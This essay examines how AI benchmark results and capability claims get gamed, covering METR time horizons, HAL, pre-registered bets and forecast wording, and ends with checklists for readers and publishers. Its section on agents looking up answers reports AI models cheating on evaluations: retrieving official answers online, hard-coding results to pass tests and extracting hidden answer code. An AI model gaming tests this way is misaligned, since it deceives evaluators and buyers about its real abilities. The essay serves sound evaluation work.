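Gaming here means making a model look better at some kind of work without making it better at that work. Neither premise holds in general, but both fit some disputes well. xAI's chart left out o3-mini-high's score with 64 answers, and nobody could rank the models fairly without it. When a Princeton team published costs next to accuracy, readers could see that an elaborate coding agent cost far more than simple retries that worked better.

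### Numbers in plain view

Sometimes the unfavourable number is public but people don't quote it. Google's report on Gemini included the MMLU scores on which GPT-4 led. Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* describes a newer case, a programming leaderboard called Senior SWE-Bench. Its page shows that GPT-5.6 Sol was much cheaper than Claude Opus 4.8, but most of the discussions Luu saw mentioned only the headline scores of 25.0% and 24.4%, a gap too small to mean anything. The headline results also came from different effort settings, "max" for Anthropic's newest models and "xhigh" for OpenAI's.

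This is one person's impression of online discussion, so it doesn't prove much. The practical benefit of publishing costs is largely untested, because there is no well-known study of whether developers' claims changed after a leaderboard began reporting them.

A developer that publishes its own frontier chart can add dimensions until its model is on the frontier. If it publishes a single combined score instead, it can choose how much each dimension counts. Even if every number is correct, the developer chooses the tasks, the harness, the model version and how to define cost, and it may have trained the model on similar tasks.

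### Which tasks, and who marks them

DeepSWE, another programming benchmark that Luu examined, has 113 tasks. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on 57 of them and worse on 22, and they tied on the other 34. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand tries, so the lead on these tasks is real. But Luu, judging mostly by the tasks' names and programming languages, found only about one that resembled Luu's own recent work. A buyer whose work has so little in common with the tasks can learn very little from the lead, even if it is carefully plotted against cost.

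A benchmark is easier to game when only a few of its tasks decide the result. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, examined METR's time horizons, which had risen that year from about one hour to about four for the leading models. Only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, and only six took between two and four. The task descriptions were public, and many of the tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer that wanted a longer horizon could train its model on similar tasks. The essay doesn't claim that anyone did this on purpose. Developers have other reasons to train for such work, and a longer horizon could be a side effect.

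The essay also shows how much a few tasks can affect a result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It failed all the tasks that take two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on cybersecurity, in which case the choice of tasks made it look less capable than it was.

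We can estimate what one extra success was worth. Fourteen tasks between one and four hours means about seven for each doubling of task length. If the slope of METR's curve stays the same and all tasks count equally, one more solved task lengthens the horizon by a seventh of a doubling:

new horizon / old horizon = 2^(1/7) ≈ 1.10.

One task therefore adds about 10% and two add about 22%. That could easily be enough to beat a close rival's record, but it couldn't produce a trend in which horizons doubled several times. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the method's main authors wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. If readers ignore differences that small, developers have much less to gain from training for a few tasks.

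The essay also suggested that METR's exponential trend follows almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve, but this argument was weaker. A METR employee replied in the comments with a different curve that still gave exponential growth, and another reader got a similar trend without assuming any particular curve. Neither reply refutes the objection about the choice of tasks.

The next version of METR's test more than doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR (2026) reported in February that models had nearly exhausted the new set. About 15% of the tasks are public, according to a March note by METR (2026). Keeping the rest private stops a developer from copying them, but not from training on the same kinds of work. According to the January note, any task a program can mark can also be used for training.

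Tasks that call for judgement, like those Kinniment and colleagues added in November, should be harder to train for. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply when no program can check the answer. But the score on such tasks depends on who or what marks the answers. Senior SWE-Bench uses an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge whether a solution is "tasteful". When Luu had it mark the same solutions ten more times, its verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. Replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol cut the number of solutions judged tasteful by more than half.

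Fixed cut-offs made this worse. A solution failed if it was at least twice as long as the reference. On one task where the reference changed a single line, Claude Opus 4.7 failed for spreading what looks like the same fix over several lines for readability.

### Agents that looked up the answers

Shortcuts are even harder to see in a score. For the HAL agent leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 records of agents' work on three benchmarks, then checked a sample by hand. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, they found eight cases in which an agent got the official answer online, from either a copy of the benchmark on the data-sharing site Hugging Face or a research paper. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

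Eight cases are too few to explain the leaderboard as a whole. A more serious problem nearly affected the team's own results. An agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service test, had some of the benchmark's examples in its instructions. The researchers noticed only after they had paid for the runs, and excluded that agent.

Adding cost to the report doesn't expose a shortcut and can make it look like efficiency. Suppose an honest agent spends $2 per task and solves half of them, so each solved task costs $4. Now suppose it finds the answer online for one task in five, at a cost of $0.20, and works as before on the rest. Its score rises to 60% and its cost per solved task falls to

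(0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $0.20) / 0.6 ≈ $2.73.

The agent that cheats now dominates the honest one, and could push it off the frontier.

Cheating can also change a headline figure by a large factor. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if the flagged runs count as failures, but beyond the range in which METR trusts its test if they count as successes. The 11.3-hour figure is better evidence of what the model can do without cheating, though it still depends on METR having caught the cheating.

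Independent developers run into gaming too. In *Sol loves to cheat*, jumploops (2026) describes building a harness in which one agent supervises others. jumploops reports reaching 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, then discovering that GPT-5.6 Sol had started to cheat. Someone who saw only the score would probably have credited the harness.

### Harness, version and price

Using the same harness for every model can still favour one developer. In HAL's web tests, Anthropic's models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's did better in SeeAct. Letting each model use its best harness avoids this problem but rewards whoever spent longest on tuning. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of HAL's 24 comparisons on two benchmarks. METR chooses a harness for each model using a small, separate set of tasks, which at least keeps the choice from depending on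 the test results.

An outside tester can also unknowingly test a different model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some hosting companies replace the model behind a name without notice, and that services that pass requests to several hosts may supply differently compressed versions. A rerun that disagrees with the original score therefore doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The tester should record the date and the host as well as the model's name.

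"Cost" can mean the list price, a discounted price or what the developer pays to run the model. Outsiders can check the first two if they know the date, but can rarely check the third. HAL used prices from 24 September 2025, after OpenAI had cut o3's price by 80%. At its launch price, o3 would have cost five times as much for the same work. Measuring tokens instead avoids the effect of price changes, but can put different models on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on HAL's cost frontier for one of eight benchmarks and on its token frontier for three.

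### What a reader could notice

The table lists nine ways to make a model look better and whether a reader could notice each from four kinds of evidence.

| Manoeuvre | Single score | Frontier | Cost-adjusted number | Independent rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend far more per task than rivals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tester records costs |
| Quote only the budget at which the model leads | No | Yes, if it includes every budget | No | Yes, if the tester varies the budget |
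| Leave out a strong rival | No | No | No | Yes, if the tester picks the rivals |
| Choose favourable tasks | No | No | No | Only with other tasks |
| Give one's own model a better harness | No | No | No | Yes, if the tester tunes each model equally |
| Test a version that customers can't use | No | No | No | Yes, if the tester uses the public version |
| Train on similar tasks | No | No | No | Only with unfamiliar kinds of task |
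| Let agents look up answers | No | No | No | Only if someone reads the records |
| Present a temporary discount as the normal price | Not relevant | No | No | Yes, if the tester publishes tokens and dated prices |

A frontier helps against the first two manoeuvres, and a cost-adjusted number helps against only the first. Both manoeuvres are common, so this is useful. Publishing costs makes it harder to buy a high score with undisclosed spending, which is a narrower conclusion than people usually draw. Making the other manoeuvres harder requires an outsider who can choose the tasks, run the models and read the records.

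Outsiders aren't always free to report what they find. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of its research. METR disclosed both restrictions, so readers can at least take them into account.

### Bets with the terms written down

Many of these choices do less harm if people make them before anyone knows the result. People who bet on AI progress have good reason to do this, because they lose money if the wording is loose. In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached by 2026 (*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*).

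They specified many details that benchmark charts often leave out. Programming scores counted only first attempts, and each program had to pass every test. Mathematics scores had to be achieved without a calculator. Results didn't count if test examples had been in the training data. For the milestone about a billion-dollar training run, computing was priced at the lowest rate charged by any of three named cloud companies.

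One milestone was a robot that could load and unload a dishwasher:

| Term | What the bet specified |
|---|---|
| Speed | Less than 120% of the average human time, taken from a named time study |
| Quality | Errors in under 1% of full tests, where an error is anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish |
| Conditions | Natural starting arrangements, with no movements programmed in advance |
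| Evidence | A credible public video or report that gives malfunction rates and allows readers to time at least ten dishes |
| Disputes | Ask the first author of that evidence whether the robot qualifies |

The speed and quality conditions matter because a robot could easily meet one by sacrificing the other. The last two terms are the weakest. A video of ten dishes can show speed, but it is far too short to show an error rate below 1%, and the person who settles disputes would have an interest in saying yes.

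Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, long before the deadline. The terms made it clear who had won, but the two sides still disagreed about what the result meant. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, the mathematics benchmark in the bet. After later downloading it, Barnett estimated that about 80% of its problems were routine and concluded that the benchmark was easier than expected, not that the models were surprisingly good. Others thought that Barnett should now expect advanced AI much sooner. Reading a sample of the problems before the bet would have prevented much of this disagreement.

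Writing down in advance what each outcome would mean also helps. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Epoch AI warned that a gold medal could mean very different things depending on whether the problems suited AI. Google and OpenAI then both reached gold by solving the same five of the six problems. Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder. This objection is more convincing because Epoch AI had raised the issue of difficulty beforehand.

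The deadline in a claim can be ambiguous. The AI researcher Paul Christiano and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad (IMO). According to the description of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the main confusion was between "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO", which takes place in July. Christiano had put the chance below 4% early in the discussion and at 8% once they had a definition to bet on, partly because of a closer look at past problems. He also planned to be more suspicious of a result announced long after the exam, since developers might have adjusted their system to the problems.

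### Rewriting the StarCraft forecast

In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to beat the best human players of StarCraft II, a fast strategy game, at least half the time, given a video of the screen. The median estimate was an even chance within five years. By 2019, Google DeepMind's AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of players but lost to the champions.

An analyst who graded the survey's forecasts in early 2023 first counted this one as met, then changed the verdict after a reader objected that "the best" must mean the champions. Another reader thought either verdict was reasonable. AlphaStar's developers had limited how fast it could act, and a faster version might have beaten anyone, but AlphaStar didn't work from the image on the screen. The forecast was also only about when the task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do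 it within a year if it chose to, which nobody can observe directly.

A version that both sides could have accepted in 2016 might read:

> By 31 December 2021, a program wins at least 10 of 20 games of StarCraft II against players in the top ten of [named world ranking] on the day of the first game. It receives only the video of the screen and takes at most [number] actions per minute. Nobody changes the program during the series, and the organisers publish all 20 games. [Named referee] settles disputes. If nobody stages such a series, the bet is void.

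The sceptic gets elite opponents and a limit on speed, and the optimist's program doesn't have to beat one particular champion. Twenty games are enough to separate programs that win clearly more than half their games from those that win clearly fewer. If games are independent, a program that wins 30% of its games in the long run has about a 5% chance of passing, and one that wins 70% has about a 98% chance. A program that wins exactly half would pass 59% of the time, so both sides have to accept some luck in a close case.

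The last sentence of the rewritten forecast deals with the word "feasible". The same survey gave a 90% chance that AI would beat humans at the mobile game Angry Birds by 2022. The analyst counted that forecast as missed, but probably only because no leading laboratory had seriously tried. Calling off the bet in such cases means neither side can win merely because nobody ran the test. AlphaStar's 2019 results would not have met the rewritten terms because AlphaStar didn't play from the video, and both sides could have agreed on that at once.

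### Two checklists

For readers of a capability claim:

- Fill in the claim template and note which slots the report leaves empty.
- Search the full report for the numbers missing from the headline. They are often there.
- Count the tasks that decide the ranking. If one or two more successes would reverse it, treat the models as equal.
- Find out who chose the tasks, the rivals and the harnesses, and who marked the answers.
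- Check whether anyone read the agents' records, and what the score would be if suspicious runs counted as failures.
- Recalculate the cost from token counts at today's list prices.
- See whether the developer could veto or redact the tester's findings.

For people who publish results:

- Before testing, write down the main metric, the budgets, the rivals and the result that would count against the claim.
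- Read a sample of the tasks first, to make sure that success would mean what the claim says.
- Choose each model's harness on tasks that aren't in the test.
- Keep some tasks private, and disclose any training on similar ones.
- Publish every run, including failures, with the model version, host, date, token counts and prices.
- Give the score with and without runs flagged for cheating.
- Let someone outside rerun the test, and agree beforehand that they can publish whatever they find.
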